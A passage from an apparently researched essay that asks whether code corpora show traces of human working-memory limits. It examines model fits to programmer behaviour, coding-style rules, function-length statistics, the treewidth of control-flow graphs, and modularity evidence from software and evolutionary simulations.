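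Centaur's mean loss was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, Centaur typically gave the real answer about 25% more probability. Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies. The overall effect size, which compares the average improvement with how much the improvements vary, was only 0.17. If the improvements followed a bell curve, Centaur would have made the better prediction for about 57% of answers.

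An effect this small can still be statistically reliable because there were about 25,000 answers. Nearly half came from one study in which 121 people each rated the readability of 100 pieces of code. Knowing how people use rating scales would help explain those ratings, even if it didn't explain how people understand programs.

Lehmen and colleagues removed information from the models' input to find the source of the improvement. When neither model was given the code that participants were reading, Centaur's advantage over Llama shrank from 0.17 to 0.13. About three quarters of the advantage remained, so most of it probably comes from familiarity with how people behave in experiments. The drop may also mean, as they conclude, that Centaur makes better use of the code than Llama does.

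Three of the studies used short patterns of code known to mislead readers, such as an expression that both uses a variable and changes it. A model of human behavior should be especially useful here, because knowing what the code does is not enough to predict how a reader will misread it. Centaur did a little better than Llama in the largest of these studies, about the same in another and slightly worse in the third. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that such patterns may involve kinds of thinking rare in Centaur's training data.

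The test therefore supports only the claim that general data about human behaviour made one model slightly better at predicting people who read code. It does not single out working memory, because nobody retrained Centaur without the memory experiments. It also tests whether data from psychology helps with code, while someone cleaning a corpus needs to know how much a model could learn about psychology from code. Llama had also been trained on a great deal of human writing before the test.

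### Rules that appeal to memory

Many programmers learn to keep functions small from rules rather than from experience of their own limits, and some of these rules mention memory. *Best Practices for Scientific Computing* (Wilson, Aruliah and colleagues, 2013) advises scientists to divide programs into easily understood functions because readers can remember only a handful of facts at once. The Linux kernel's style guide says that a function should have no more than five to ten local variables, since a brain can easily keep track of about seven things. It also asks for functions that fit on one or two screens and warns against more than three levels of indentation.

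Miller's estimate of seven was for simple items, but one dense line of code may contain half a dozen things to remember. The source code also stays on the screen, so programmers don't have to memorise every variable in a function. In *Toward a Theory of Programming Language and Reasoning Assistant Design*, Coblenz (2021) points out that a function probably has more than four lines, and that programmers cope by grouping facts, writing them down and relying on long-term memory.

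McCabe's limit of 10 has even less to do with measurements of memory. McCabe called it reasonable but not magical, and tools such as SonarQube later made it a default setting. *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!* (Pinto and de Souza, 2022) describes how a similar limit arose at the Brazilian company Zup Innovation. The team gave each class (a group of related functions and data) points for its branches, conditions, error handling and links to other code. Under these rules, `if (a > b && c < d)` adds three points.

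A class with more than 10 points had to be rewritten, though the team sometimes relaxed this limit in practice. The team's method cites the "Magical Number Seven", but 10 was the first number suggested, and nobody changed it. The developers chose only five kinds of point partly because they had to count them by hand. They left out one kind of small unnamed function when they couldn't agree on whether it was hard to understand.

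Rules like these affect code whether or not they are right about memory. In a study of 22 open-source projects, SonarSource counted 77% as accepting its Cognitive Complexity score because their developers fixed code flagged as too complex. If many teams limit their functions to a score of 10, a corpus will contain an unusual number of functions that score 9 or 10. This pattern is a shared human trace, but it comes from a convention. An AI that took it for a measurement of human memory would be wrong about memory, though it would still have learned something about what programmers believe.

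### Seven parts at every level

Some writers extend the rule of seven to whole programs. Fernández (2018), in *Hierarchical Complexity*, imagines a program with seven lines in each function, seven functions in each class, seven classes in each package and seven packages in all. Its size is

7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 lines

Another level makes 16,807 lines, and one more makes 117,649. In general, a program with d levels of parts above the individual line has

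S = 7^(d+1)

lines. Fernández says openly that Miller's study does not justify using the number in this way, but considers it a reasonable guess at how many things a person can consider together.

The formula is less informative than it looks, because almost any large program will fit it if one can choose both the number of levels and anywhere between 5 and 9 parts per level. With 5 parts per level instead of 7, a program with five levels has about 16,000 lines, and with 9 it has about 531,000.

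Fernández then measured 12 large free software packages, downloaded in 2006 and 2007 and totaling about 24 million lines. The table shows the averages. The last column leaves out folders that contain only one item.

| Package | Language | Lines per function | Functions per file | Items per folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBoss | Java | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| NetBeans | Java | 8.6 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Eclipse | Java | 9.5 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
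| KDE | C++ | 12.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| KOffice | C++ | 16.0 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| SeaMonkey | C++ | 17.1 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| OpenOffice.org | C++ | 30.2 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| GNOME | C | 24.1 | 16.4 | 10.3 |
| Linux | C | 25.2 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| OpenSolaris | C | 35.6 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Emacs | Lisp | 24.6 | 25.3 | 48.4 |
| XEmacs packages | Lisp | 24.7 | 17.6 | 18.8 |

Only two packages had between five and nine lines per function, and only one had that many functions per file. Eight had between five and nine items per folder, but the number fell to three when Fernández left out folders with a single item. This pattern depends so much on how one counts folders that it is poor evidence of a limit in the brain.

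Linux is successful but departs far from the rule. With seven parts per level, its 3.4 million lines would need almost seven levels above the individual line. By Fernández's measure, it has fewer than five, because each level contains more parts than the rule allows.

### How long functions are

The average length of a function varies about fourfold across these packages, from 8.6 lines in JBoss and NetBeans to 35.6 in OpenSolaris. Java programmers presumably have the same memory capacity as C programmers, so most of the difference must come from the languages, the tasks, local conventions or the method of counting. Fernández divided all the lines in a package by the number of functions, so declarations outside functions raise the average.

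Memory could still contribute to these differences. A Java program often contains many tiny functions that only read or change a single value, which lowers the average length without making the remaining functions any easier. Memory might set a rough upper limit on a function's difficulty, while the language determines how many lines it takes to reach that limit. But the average length doesn't measure the limit. Linux's average of 25 lines is much closer to the 24 lines of an old computer screen than to seven, but that isn't good evidence that the screen explains the average either.

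Averages also hide how function lengths are distributed. Usually many functions are short and a few run to hundreds of lines. The average over all 12 packages is about 19 lines. Ninety functions of 8 lines and ten of 120 would give almost the same average, though none of them is close to 19 lines long.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues' data show a similar tail in complexity. Among 50 Java functions from real projects, the median Cognitive Complexity was 7.5 and the highest was 46. Researchers chose these functions for an experiment, not at random, but the functions still show how far professional code can exceed the usual limits.

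The distribution of function lengths has a long tail, which suggests that code gets harder to work with as functions grow and that programmers sometimes accept the difficulty. If people could not work with more than a certain amount of code, the distribution would stop at that point. Programmers may accept a long list of independent cases, for example, because a reader can consider each case alone. Anyone who cleans a corpus should therefore compare whole distributions. A tool that moved the average from 19 lines to 60 could still leave short functions common and long ones rare.

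### Mistakes that come from forgetting

The mistakes programmers make may also reflect how memory works. Psychologists have found that people are prone to forget a last step once they have achieved their main goal, such as taking the original out of the machine after photocopying a page. The following C function contains a mistake of this kind. It reads an order from a file and calculates the price using the two smaller functions from the earlier example.

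```c
double total_from_file(const char *path) {
    FILE *f = fopen(path, "r");
    if (f == NULL)
        return -1;
    double price, total = 0;
    int quantity;
    while (fscanf(f, "%lf %d", &price, &quantity) == 2)
        total = total + line_total(price, quantity);
    return discount(total);
}
```

The result is correct, but the function never closes the file. It needs the line `fclose(f);` after the loop. Each call leaves another file open, so a program that runs long enough will be unable to open any more.

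A compiler will not add the missing `fclose`, because closing the file would change what the program does, and the compiler has to preserve that. It can rearrange the program's internal work, for example by copying `line_total` and `discount` into the larger function, which removes the division that made the code easier to read. Some mistakes do change form, since the C language places no requirements on a program that breaks certain rules, such as by using memory after releasing it. But an ordinary forgotten step remains in the compiled program, where a reader can find an instruction to open a file and no matching instruction to close it.

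Swapped values can go undetected in the same way. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a function that calculates a rectangle's area from four separate coordinates. A programmer can easily pass them in the wrong order, and the compiler will accept the call because all four are numbers. The mistake resembles the swaps in Crichton and colleagues' experiments, although a programmer might also make it by misreading the documentation.

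Coblenz suggests that forgotten requirements cause other bugs. A single function may have to be correct, fast and secure, check for errors, handle them properly and keep the program's data consistent. These six concerns may be more than a person can keep in mind at once. Coblenz offers this as a hypothesis to test. A missing security check could equally come from a programmer who never knew it was needed.

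Even a large number of forgotten last steps would be ambiguous evidence. If a programmer forgets to open a file, the program fails at once and somebody fixes it, but a program that never closes the file may work for months. Published code would therefore contain more missing last steps than missing first steps even if people forgot both equally often. A fairer comparison would use mistakes recorded while programmers were still typing, before testing had removed the obvious ones.

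## Measuring how readable the control flow is

A program's control flow is the order in which it can carry out its instructions. A processor can jump from any instruction to any other, and the `goto` command lets programmers do the same, but they rarely use it. In *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) counted 1,367 `goto` statements in 7,355 functions from popular C packages, fewer than one for every five functions. The usual explanation is that people find arbitrary jumps hard to follow. If that is right, orderly control flow is evidence of a limit that human minds share. Graph theory offers a way to measure how orderly it is.

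### Dijkstra's case against goto

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), argued that people are good at grasping fixed relations and poor at picturing processes that unfold in time. He concluded that programmers should make the text of a program correspond as simply as possible to what happens when it runs.

Suppose someone pauses `order_total`, the earlier function that adds up an order. To record how far it has got, they need only the current line of code and the number of the current round of the loop. If the pause comes inside `line_total`, they also need the line of code that called it. A reader can use this record to tell what `total` means. After three complete rounds, `total` is the sum of the first three order lines. In the fourth round, just after the addition, `i` is still 3 but `total` covers four order lines.

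With unrestricted jumps, a program can reach the same line by many routes, and there may be no helpful way to describe its progress. Counting every action since the start would identify a point in the run, but it would not help a reader work out what `total` means there.

Dijkstra had noticed that programmers who used `goto` more often tended to be worse programmers, but the letter reports no experiments. Its claim about minds is that people have difficulty picturing change over time, which is not quite a claim about working memory. Still, a reader who has to remember which jump led to a line has one more thing to keep in mind.

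In 1966 Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini showed that any program can be written without `goto`, using only three constructs: doing one thing after another, choosing between alternatives, and repeating something while a condition holds. Code written this way is called structured. Wulf added in *A Case Against the GOTO* that the good uses of `goto` fall into a few cases that special commands can handle. Modern languages have such commands, including `break`, which leaves a loop early, `continue`, which skips to the loop's next round, and `return`, which leaves a function.

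### Control-flow graphs and treewidth

A control-flow graph has a node for each stretch of code without jumps and an edge for each possible jump between them. Cai and Goharshady (2026) explain in *Efficient Algorithms for Partial Constraint Satisfaction Problems over Control-flow Graphs* that some researchers use a finer version with a node for every statement.

Treewidth is a number that says how far a graph is from being a tree, ignoring the direction of its edges. To find it, put the nodes into overlapping groups, called bags, and connect the bags to form a tree. Three rules apply:

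- Every node is in at least one bag.
- If an edge joins two nodes, some bag contains both.
- The bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one. The treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves:

tw(G) = min (size of the largest bag − 1)

A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, and any graph with a cycle of three or more nodes has treewidth at least 2. A graph with n nodes, each joined to every other, has treewidth n − 1.

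### A grammar for control flow

Some graphs have low treewidth but cannot come from a structured program. A graph of six nodes that are all joined to one another has a treewidth of 5, which is low enough for a structured program, but it has 15 edges. Each point in a structured program has at most two ways to continue, so six nodes can have at most 12 edges between them.

Cai, Goharshady and colleagues (2026), in *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs*, give a grammar that produces exactly the graphs of structured programs. Every graph in it has four special nodes: a start S, an end T, a node B that `break` jumps to and a node C that `continue` jumps to. The smallest graphs have only these nodes and one edge. It runs from S to T for an ordinary statement, from S to B for `break`, and from S to C for `continue`. Three operations build larger graphs:

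- **Series** (G₁ ⊗ G₂) joins the end of one graph to the start of another, for code that runs in sequence.
- **Parallel** (G₁ ⊕ G₂) joins two graphs at both their starts and their ends, for the two branches of an `if`.
- **Loop** (G₁^⊛) puts four new special nodes around a graph and adds five edges: S → S₁ to enter the body, S → T to leave the loop, T₁ → S to test the condition again, C₁ → S for `continue`, and B₁ → T for `break`.

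Series and parallel also merge the two graphs' B nodes and their C nodes.

In this notation, `order_total` is

(`total = 0`) ⊗ (`i = 0`) ⊗ (add a line ⊗ `i++`)^⊛ ⊗ (`return discount(total)`)

The two statements in the loop's body form a chain of three nodes. The loop operation adds a node for the test before this chain and another for the exit. Joining everything in series gives eight nodes, numbered here in the order of the text:

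| Edge | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | `total = 0` |
| 2 → 3 | `i = 0` |
| 3 → 4 | `i < n` is true, so the loop's body starts |
| 4 → 5 | The function adds a line of the order |
| 5 → 6 | `i++` |
| 6 → 3 | The program goes back to the test |
| 3 → 7 | `i < n` is false, so the loop ends |
| 7 → 8 | `return discount(total)` |

The table omits the B and C nodes, because `order_total` never jumps to them and they do not affect its treewidth.

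Nodes 3, 4, 5 and 6 form a cycle, so the treewidth is at least 2. The following row of bags satisfies all three rules:

{1, 2} – {2, 3} – {3, 4, 5} – {3, 5, 6} – {3, 7} – {7, 8}

The largest bags contain three nodes, so the treewidth is 2. In the coarser graph, the loop's whole body is one node, joined to the test in both directions. The cycle disappears when we ignore direction, and the treewidth falls to 1. Anyone comparing two corpora should therefore draw both sets of graphs the same way.

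### Bounds and measurements

In 1998 Mikkel Thorup proved that the control-flow graphs of programs without `goto` have treewidth at most 6 in languages such as C and Pascal. *The Treewidth of Java Programs* (Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle, 2002) explains where the 6 comes from. If every loop and branch has one way in and one way out, the treewidth is at most 2, however long the program is. Four features can each add 1: `break`, `continue`, `return`, and conditions such as `a && b`, where the program skips the second test if the first fails.

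Using one of these features many times adds no more to the bound on treewidth than using it once. For example, every `continue` in a loop jumps to the same place, so it is enough to add that place to the loop's bags. An inner loop's bags need only the inner loop's own target. Later work found that the treewidth can reach 7 in some variants of C.

Real programs are usually well below these limits. Gustedt and colleagues analysed 9,387 methods (Java's name for functions) from Java's standard library and found an average treewidth of 2.7. Most methods had 2 or 3, and only one had 5. *lospre in linear time* (Krause, 2020) also describes values above 3 as very rare.

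Even these low figures are probably too high, because Gustedt and colleagues' program calculates an upper bound. In one small application they list in full, every method with a `return` scored at least 3 and every method without one scored 2. Their program appears to add 1 for any `return`, even on the last line, so it would probably give `order_total` a 3.

Random graphs with a similar number of edges are very different. *A note on the width of sparse random graphs* (Do, Erde and Kang, 2022) considers n nodes in which each pair is joined with probability d/n, so a node has about d edges on average. As n grows, the treewidth is almost certain to be at most 2 if d is below 1, but grows in proportion to n if d is above 1.

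A control-flow graph is above this threshold. Connecting n nodes takes at least n − 1 edges, and each edge has two ends, so the average number of edges at each node is close to 2 or higher. A large random graph with that many edges would have a large treewidth, but the graph of a long structured program does not. The contrast means little for short functions, which don't have enough nodes for a large treewidth. It also compares programs with random graphs rather than human programs with random programs.

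### Low treewidth without readability

Treewidth leaves out much of what makes control flow easy or hard to follow. Ten loops nested inside one another, with no early exits, have a treewidth of 2, although deep nesting is hard to read. A hundred loops in a row also have a treewidth of 2. An early `return` can raise the treewidth to 3, even when it spares the reader a level of nesting.

A mechanical way of removing `goto` shows how large the gap can be. Number the parts of a program, keep the number of the next part in a variable, and put everything inside one loop. Applied to `order_total`, this gives:

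```c
double order_total(struct line *lines, int n) {
    double total, result;
    int i, next = 1;
    while (next != 0) {
        if (next == 1) {
            total = 0;
            i = 0;
            next = 2;
        } else if (next == 2) {
            if (i < n) next = 3; else next = 4;
        } else if (next == 3) {
            total = total + line_total(lines[i].price, lines[i].quantity);
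            i = i + 1;
            next = 2;
        } else {
            result = discount(total);
            next = 0;
        }
    }
    return result;
}
```

This version is structured, gives the same results and still has a treewidth of 2. But a reader can no longer tell from the number of rounds how many lines the function has added, and has to keep track of `next` to follow the program. The same method works on a program full of tangled jumps, but the result is just as tangled. Dijkstra advised against translating programs mechanically because the new version is unlikely to be any clearer than the old one.

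Cleaning a corpus could therefore make its control flow much harder to read without changing its treewidth. Treewidth can reveal some kinds of tangled jumps, but a low value isn't evidence that the code is easy to read.

### Which compiler optimisations keep the structure

Some changes that compilers make keep the control flow structured. Krause's method finds calculations that a program repeats and changes the program to do them once and store the result. If both branches of an `if` need `a[i]`, the compiler can fetch it before the branch. This places a new statement on an existing edge of the control-flow graph, which lengthens a path but doesn't change the graph's overall shape.

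Copying a function into its caller also keeps the structure if the function has one entry and one exit, because the copy replaces a single edge with a larger graph that the grammar can also produce. Copying `discount` into `order_total` adds a choice near the end, but the treewidth of `order_total` is still 2.

Other optimisations create jumps that the grammar does not allow. Jump threading lets a program skip a test when an earlier test has already settled the answer. Basque and colleagues give an example based on the Linux kernel, which a shorter version can illustrate:

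```c
if (waiting && fast)
    start_next();
refresh();
if (fast)
    unlock();
```

If the program has run `start_next`, then `fast` must be true. The compiler can therefore copy `refresh()` for this route and add a jump from the copy straight to `unlock()`. The other route still needs the second test. There are now two ways into `unlock()`, and one bypasses the `if` that used to contain it. No combination of series, parallel and loop operations produces this graph.

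To see how common such changes are, Basque and colleagues compiled a collection of standard command-line tools with the compiler GCC. They then ran a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and counted the `goto` statements in its output. There were 3,002 with GCC's usual optimisations. Turning off jump threading reduced the number to 2,121, and turning off six more groups of optimisations reduced it to 602. Some of the remaining `goto` statements were written by the original programmers, and others came from changes that GCC makes even at its lowest setting.

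Breaking the structure does not necessarily raise the treewidth much. The graph in the `unlock` example still has a treewidth of 2, and putting the code inside a loop raises it only to 3. According to Krause, each `goto` target raises the limit on a C function's treewidth by 1. Cai and colleagues note that real programs with `goto` often have a low treewidth anyway, and that nobody knows whether there is a deeper reason. To judge what compilation has removed, it is therefore better to check whether a graph fits the grammar than to measure its treewidth.

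### Evidence about the language's designers

The limit on treewidth depends on the language. Krause lists the following bounds, where g is the number of places in a function that a `goto` or a labelled jump can lead to:

| Language | Highest possible treewidth |
|---|---|
| Algol and Pascal | 2 + g |
| Modula-2 | 5 |
| C under the MISRA-C:2004 coding standard | 5 |
| Ada | 6 + g |
| Java | 6 + g |
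| C | 7 + g |

Every Modula-2 program has a treewidth of at most 5, whether a person or a random generator wrote it. A treewidth of 5 or less therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether a person wrote the program. At most, the bound is evidence about the people who designed Modula-2.

Designers often had human readers in mind. Gustedt and colleagues write that Java has no `goto` because people thought it made programs less clear. But structure also helps compilers. Erosa and Hendren write in *Taming Control Flow* that structured programs are often simpler and more efficient for an optimising compiler to handle, and they give an algorithm that removes every `goto` from a C program for this purpose.

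Compilers have to decide which variables to keep in registers, the processor's few fastest storage places. Finding the best choice is extremely slow for arbitrary graphs. By using the grammar, Cai and colleagues found it in about 4 microseconds per function on average, compared with 1.2 seconds for an older method based on treewidth, though a few hundred slow cases account for most of the older method's average. Designers who dropped `goto` before Thorup's theorem appeared in 1998 could still have known that structured code was easier to compile.

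WebAssembly, a compact code that web browsers run, is a good test because mainly machines process it. Its loops and branches must nest properly. Ben Titzer, in *WebAssembly* (2025), explains that the designers chose this to make programs smaller, let browsers check them quickly, and simplify compilers. None of these reasons involves human memory. The example is not fully independent of human influence, though, since people designed WebAssembly and expected most of its code to be compiled from languages designed for people. The nesting also makes WebAssembly harder for machines to run without compiling it first.

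A language may therefore be structured to help people or to help compilers, and an AI would have to decide which. Suppose 95% of languages designed for human readers are structured, and 60% of those designed only for compilers. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so structure is weak evidence that a language was designed for human readers. A million Java programs would not strengthen that evidence, because they all share one grammar.

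Rewriting those programs in Java would not remove the evidence either. Removing it would require changing the language, for example by compiling the code, and synthetic programs in Java would reintroduce the same grammar.

Programmers' choices show in how often they use the jumps a language permits. Java allows a labelled `break`, which can leave several nested loops at once, and a labelled `continue`. With k labels, a function can have a treewidth of at least 2k + 1. Only about 0.13% of the library methods used labelled jumps, and Zaher (2023), in *Parameterized Algorithms for Scalable Interprocedural Data-flow Analysis*, calls programs with very high treewidth highly unrealistic. Ordinary `break` appeared in 3.6% of the methods and `continue` in 0.3%. A random generator might use them far more often, but so might a person whose task required more early exits. Separating the programmer's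 influence from the task's would require a contrast set of programs for the same tasks.

Programmers have more freedom in structuring data flow than control flow. A data-flow graph connects each operation that produces a value to the operations that use it. *Feasibility of Optimizations Requiring Bounded Treewidth in a Data Flow Centric Intermediate Representation* (2020) reports that the graph's treewidth can grow without limit as a program keeps more variables in use at once, and that dividing the program into modules usually prevents this. The number of variables in use is also closer to what programmers have to hold in working memory, and in Peitek and colleagues' experiment the dependencies between values tracked brain activity better than the number of branches did. Data flow is therefore a more promising place to look for traces of the programmers themselves than the treewidth of control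 flow.

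## Deciding whether modules, layers and design patterns point to human limits

Programmers also group related functions into modules, arrange the modules in layers, and reuse standard solutions known as design patterns. These practices help people understand large programs, so they could be signs of limited working memory. But a designer who never forgot anything might still have other reasons to use them.

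A module hides its inner workings behind an interface, the set of functions that other code may use. In the shop's program, `order_total`, `line_total` and `discount` could form a pricing module. The code that prints receipts could then call `order_total` without depending on how discounts work. In a layered program, each layer relies on the one below it without depending on the details further down. The printing code relies on the pricing code, which relies on C. Fernández points out that even a single line of source code usually hides several processor instructions.

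A design pattern is a named solution to a problem that programmers meet repeatedly. The best-known collection is the 1994 book *Design Patterns*, which describes 23 patterns for programs built from classes. One of them, Strategy, turns a rule into a replaceable part, so a shop can switch discounts without editing `order_total`.

### Measuring modularity

Network researchers usually measure modularity with a score called Q, which also works for programs. Draw a node for each function and an edge between two functions if one calls the other. Then divide the nodes into groups and calculate

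Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum is over the groups. The whole graph has m edges, and L of them are inside a given group. The number of edge ends in that group is d, so an edge inside it adds two and an edge that leaves it adds one. L/m is the share of edges inside the group, and (d/2m)² is roughly the share expected if the edges joined nodes at random. The graph's modularity is the highest Q that any grouping achieves.

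Suppose the shop's program has six functions, three for pricing and three for printing:

| Function | Functions it calls |
|---|---|
| `line_total` | None |
| `discount` | None |
| `order_total` | `line_total`, `discount` |
| `print_price` | None |
| `print_line` | `print_price` |
| `print_receipt` | `order_total`, `print_line`, `print_price` |

Of the six edges, two are within the pricing group, three are within the printing group, and one joins the groups. The pricing group therefore has five edge ends, and the printing group has seven.

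Q = (2/6 − (5/12)²) + (3/6 − (7/12)²) ≈ 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32

No other grouping gives a higher Q, and putting all six functions in one group gives a Q of 0. If `print_line` also calls `line_total`, to show what each line costs, there are two edges between the groups and Q falls to 0.20.

Moving files between folders does not change this score. Fernández warns that anyone could make a program look modular by rearranging its folders. Someone who cleans a corpus by putting all the files in one folder still leaves the modules in place. Small random graphs can score well above zero because the method picks the best of many groupings, so researchers often compare a program's score with the scores of random graphs of the same size.

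Q counts connections but doesn't measure what passes along them, so a call that passes one number counts as much as a call that lets another module rewrite all the caller's data. According to *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, a study of neural networks, moderately modular wiring does not prove that the parts do separate jobs. A high Q also does not explain why a program is modular.

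### The likelihood-ratio test

A feature is evidence of human limits only to the extent that designers without those limits would be less likely to produce it. Let F be the feature and H the hypothesis that the designers had ordinary human memory. The alternative, N, is that they had unlimited memory but the same tasks, the same languages and the same need to change their programs later. The likelihood ratio is

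P(F | H) / P(F | N)

The odds of H after seeing the feature equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose 99% of large programs written by people have modules. Designers with unlimited memory might also use modules, either to make programs easier to change or to reuse code. Suppose the first reason would lead them to use modules in 70% of their large programs and the second in 60%, and the two reasons act independently. Then only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of their large programs would lack modules. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.88, or about 1.1, so seeing modules would raise a person's confidence in H from 50% to only 53%. Together, the two reasons make modules very weak evidence for H, even though neither is overwhelming by itself.

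Suppose that the programmers in a collection split any function that would keep more than about seven variables in use, even when nothing else calls the new function, no rule requires the split, and the pieces always change together. If 40% of collections by designers with human memory show this habit and 2% of the others do, the habit is 20 times as likely in the first group. Observing it would raise a 50% probability that the designers had human memory to about 95%. The habit is therefore strong evidence of human memory, even though most collections by such designers lack it.

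Several weak clues can together provide stronger evidence. Ten independent features with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 2.6. But modules and layers tend to appear together for the same reasons, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

### Programs have to change

*Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) dates the formal study of software modules to 1972, when David Parnas proposed dividing programs into units that hide information from one another. Dividing programs this way makes them easier to change, as the separate `discount` function does on a small scale. A designer with perfect memory would value that ease of change too, because each extra edit takes time and needs testing.

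Evolution is a useful comparison because it has no working memory. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published simulations in which logic circuits and tiny neural networks evolved through random changes and selection. The neural networks had to recognise certain patterns on the left and right sides of an image four pixels wide and two pixels high. When the goal was always to detect a pattern on both sides, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal kept alternating between "left and right" and "left or right", Kashtan and Alon reported that the networks developed a module for each side and a small part that combined their answers, and only that part had to change when the goal did.

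This result may not be reliable. *Introduction*, an account of a project begun at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, describes a mostly failed attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment. The team tried various mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents, and got tangled networks whether the goal changed or not. They had not copied the original selection method exactly and had not yet tried the logic circuits. They suspect that alternating between the same two goals favours networks finely tuned to that one switch, and that modules help more when the changes are new to the system. Changes to software are usually new in this way. A shop, for example, rarely alternates between the same two discount rules forever.

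Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. They used a similar eight-pixel task and ran evolution 50 times for 25,000 generations, selecting only for correct answers. In another 50 runs, they also selected for a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

| Result | Correct answers alone | With connection costs |
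|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from another test. Clune and colleagues took networks that already performed perfectly and changed the goal once. The modular networks adapted much faster, although their earlier evolution had not rewarded adaptability.

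Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found both modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selection for performance alone therefore gave modular networks no advantage. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Connection costs even raised modularity, though by less than in the original task, when networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on, a task that doesn't divide into parts. So the modules in a network need not match natural divisions in its task.

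The same rival explanation applies to layers. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), simulated networks evolved a hierarchy of modules when connections were penalized. Without the penalty they did not, even when the task was hierarchical. Modules may also arise in other ways. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) traces them to a training method inspired by noise.

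The drawbacks of a connection are less clear in a program than in a brain. Connections in a brain take up space and energy, but a function call uses very little of a processor's time. Some drawbacks in software have nothing to do with human memory. Changing a function that many others use may mean rebuilding and testing all of them, and calls between computers are slow. Programmers also have to remember a connection while they edit the code at either end. If that is the main drawback, it is simply how limited human memory produces modules, and the drawbacks of connections do not count against H.

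The simulations don't show which cost matters most in real code. Clune and colleagues' networks for the pixel task had at most 23 nodes, which is also far too few to show how often designers without cognitive limits would divide a large program. But modules evolved in those networks without any limit on memory, so limited memory isn't the only reason a designer might make modules.

### Reuse makes programs shorter

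If the same code appears in several places, a programmer can put it in a function and call it by name. Suppose a piece of code is L symbols long and appears n times. Defining the function takes d extra symbols, and each call takes c. The function makes the program shorter if

nL > L + d + nc

With L = 20, d = 6 and c = 4, using a function shortens code that appears twice from 40 symbols to 34, but lengthens code that appears once from 20 to 30. A designer who wanted only the shortest program would therefore create functions only for repeated code.

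In the original order program, only `order_total` calls `line_total` or `discount`, so reuse does not explain why either exists. If `print_line` also calls `line_total`, reuse may explain `line_total`. Functions with a single caller are worth counting separately because they are better evidence than shared functions that code was shaped for human readers. However, a designer may also create a single-caller function to change or reuse it later.

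Programs can find reusable functions too. DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2021, builds a library from pieces that recur in its own solutions. In *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026) describe GrowLibm, which looks for mathematical functions worth adding to scientific software. It uses Herbie, a superoptimiser that searches for faster or more accurate ways to calculate a formula. GrowLibm collects the expressions produced during Herbie's search, merges equivalent ones, and ranks them by how often they occur, how much they need improving and how small they are.

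In PROJ, a map projection library used as one of the test programs, the expression log((1 + x) / (1 − x)) occurs in at least eight lines across five files, with various variable names and sometimes the fraction upside down. GrowLibm identified these as uses of one function. When experts wrote good versions of the functions it proposed for three scientific programs, some calculations became up to 2.2 times as fast with the same accuracy. In one case, the highest achievable accuracy rose from 56.0% to 93.5%.

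The repetition in PROJ comes largely from the mathematics of maps, and a designer with unlimited memory would have the same reason to exploit it. However, GrowLibm isn't fully independent of people, because its input was code written by people and its purpose was to decide what deserved a human expert's time. When it cuts up expressions, it also takes into account that functions with many inputs are harder to implement. GrowLibm is good evidence that reuse is a reason for a machine to create functions, but weaker evidence about how large those functions would be if no human had to work on them.

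### Teams divide programs among their members

In 1968 Melvin Conway argued that an organisation's designs will inevitably copy its communication structure, an idea now known as Conway's law. If one team writes the pricing code and another writes the printing code, each can work freely on its own part but has to negotiate anything that involves both, so the teams are likely to keep connections between the two parts few.

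MacCormack and colleagues tested it on pairs of programs that did the same job, one written by a close-knit team at a company and the other by a scattered open-source community. They measured how far a change in one part could spread through direct and indirect dependencies. In the six-function example, a change to `discount` could affect `order_total` and, through it, `print_receipt`. The open-source program was more modular in every pair, by as much as a factor of eight.

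The direction of cause is uncertain. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has suggested that open-source development needs modular code to succeed. If so, projects with tangled code may fail to attract volunteers, and a comparison of successful programs would show the same difference even if communities did not shape their code. Companies and volunteers may also differ in other ways, such as how much time they have to tidy a program before releasing it.

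*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software projects do better when developers who work on the same file, or on related files, also communicate with each other. The study used mailing lists, issue trackers and records of code changes from 25 open-source projects. The degree of match between communication and shared work had no relation to the number of bugs or the amount of code that developers later had to rewrite, whether the match was measured before, after or at the same time as these outcomes.

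This does not refute Conway's law, because teams may divide a program along their own boundaries even if the program is no better for it. If anything, it makes such boundaries more informative about people, since a boundary that follows the team chart without any technical benefit is less likely to have been chosen to improve the program. However, Mauerer and colleagues measured only two kinds of benefit, so there may be others.

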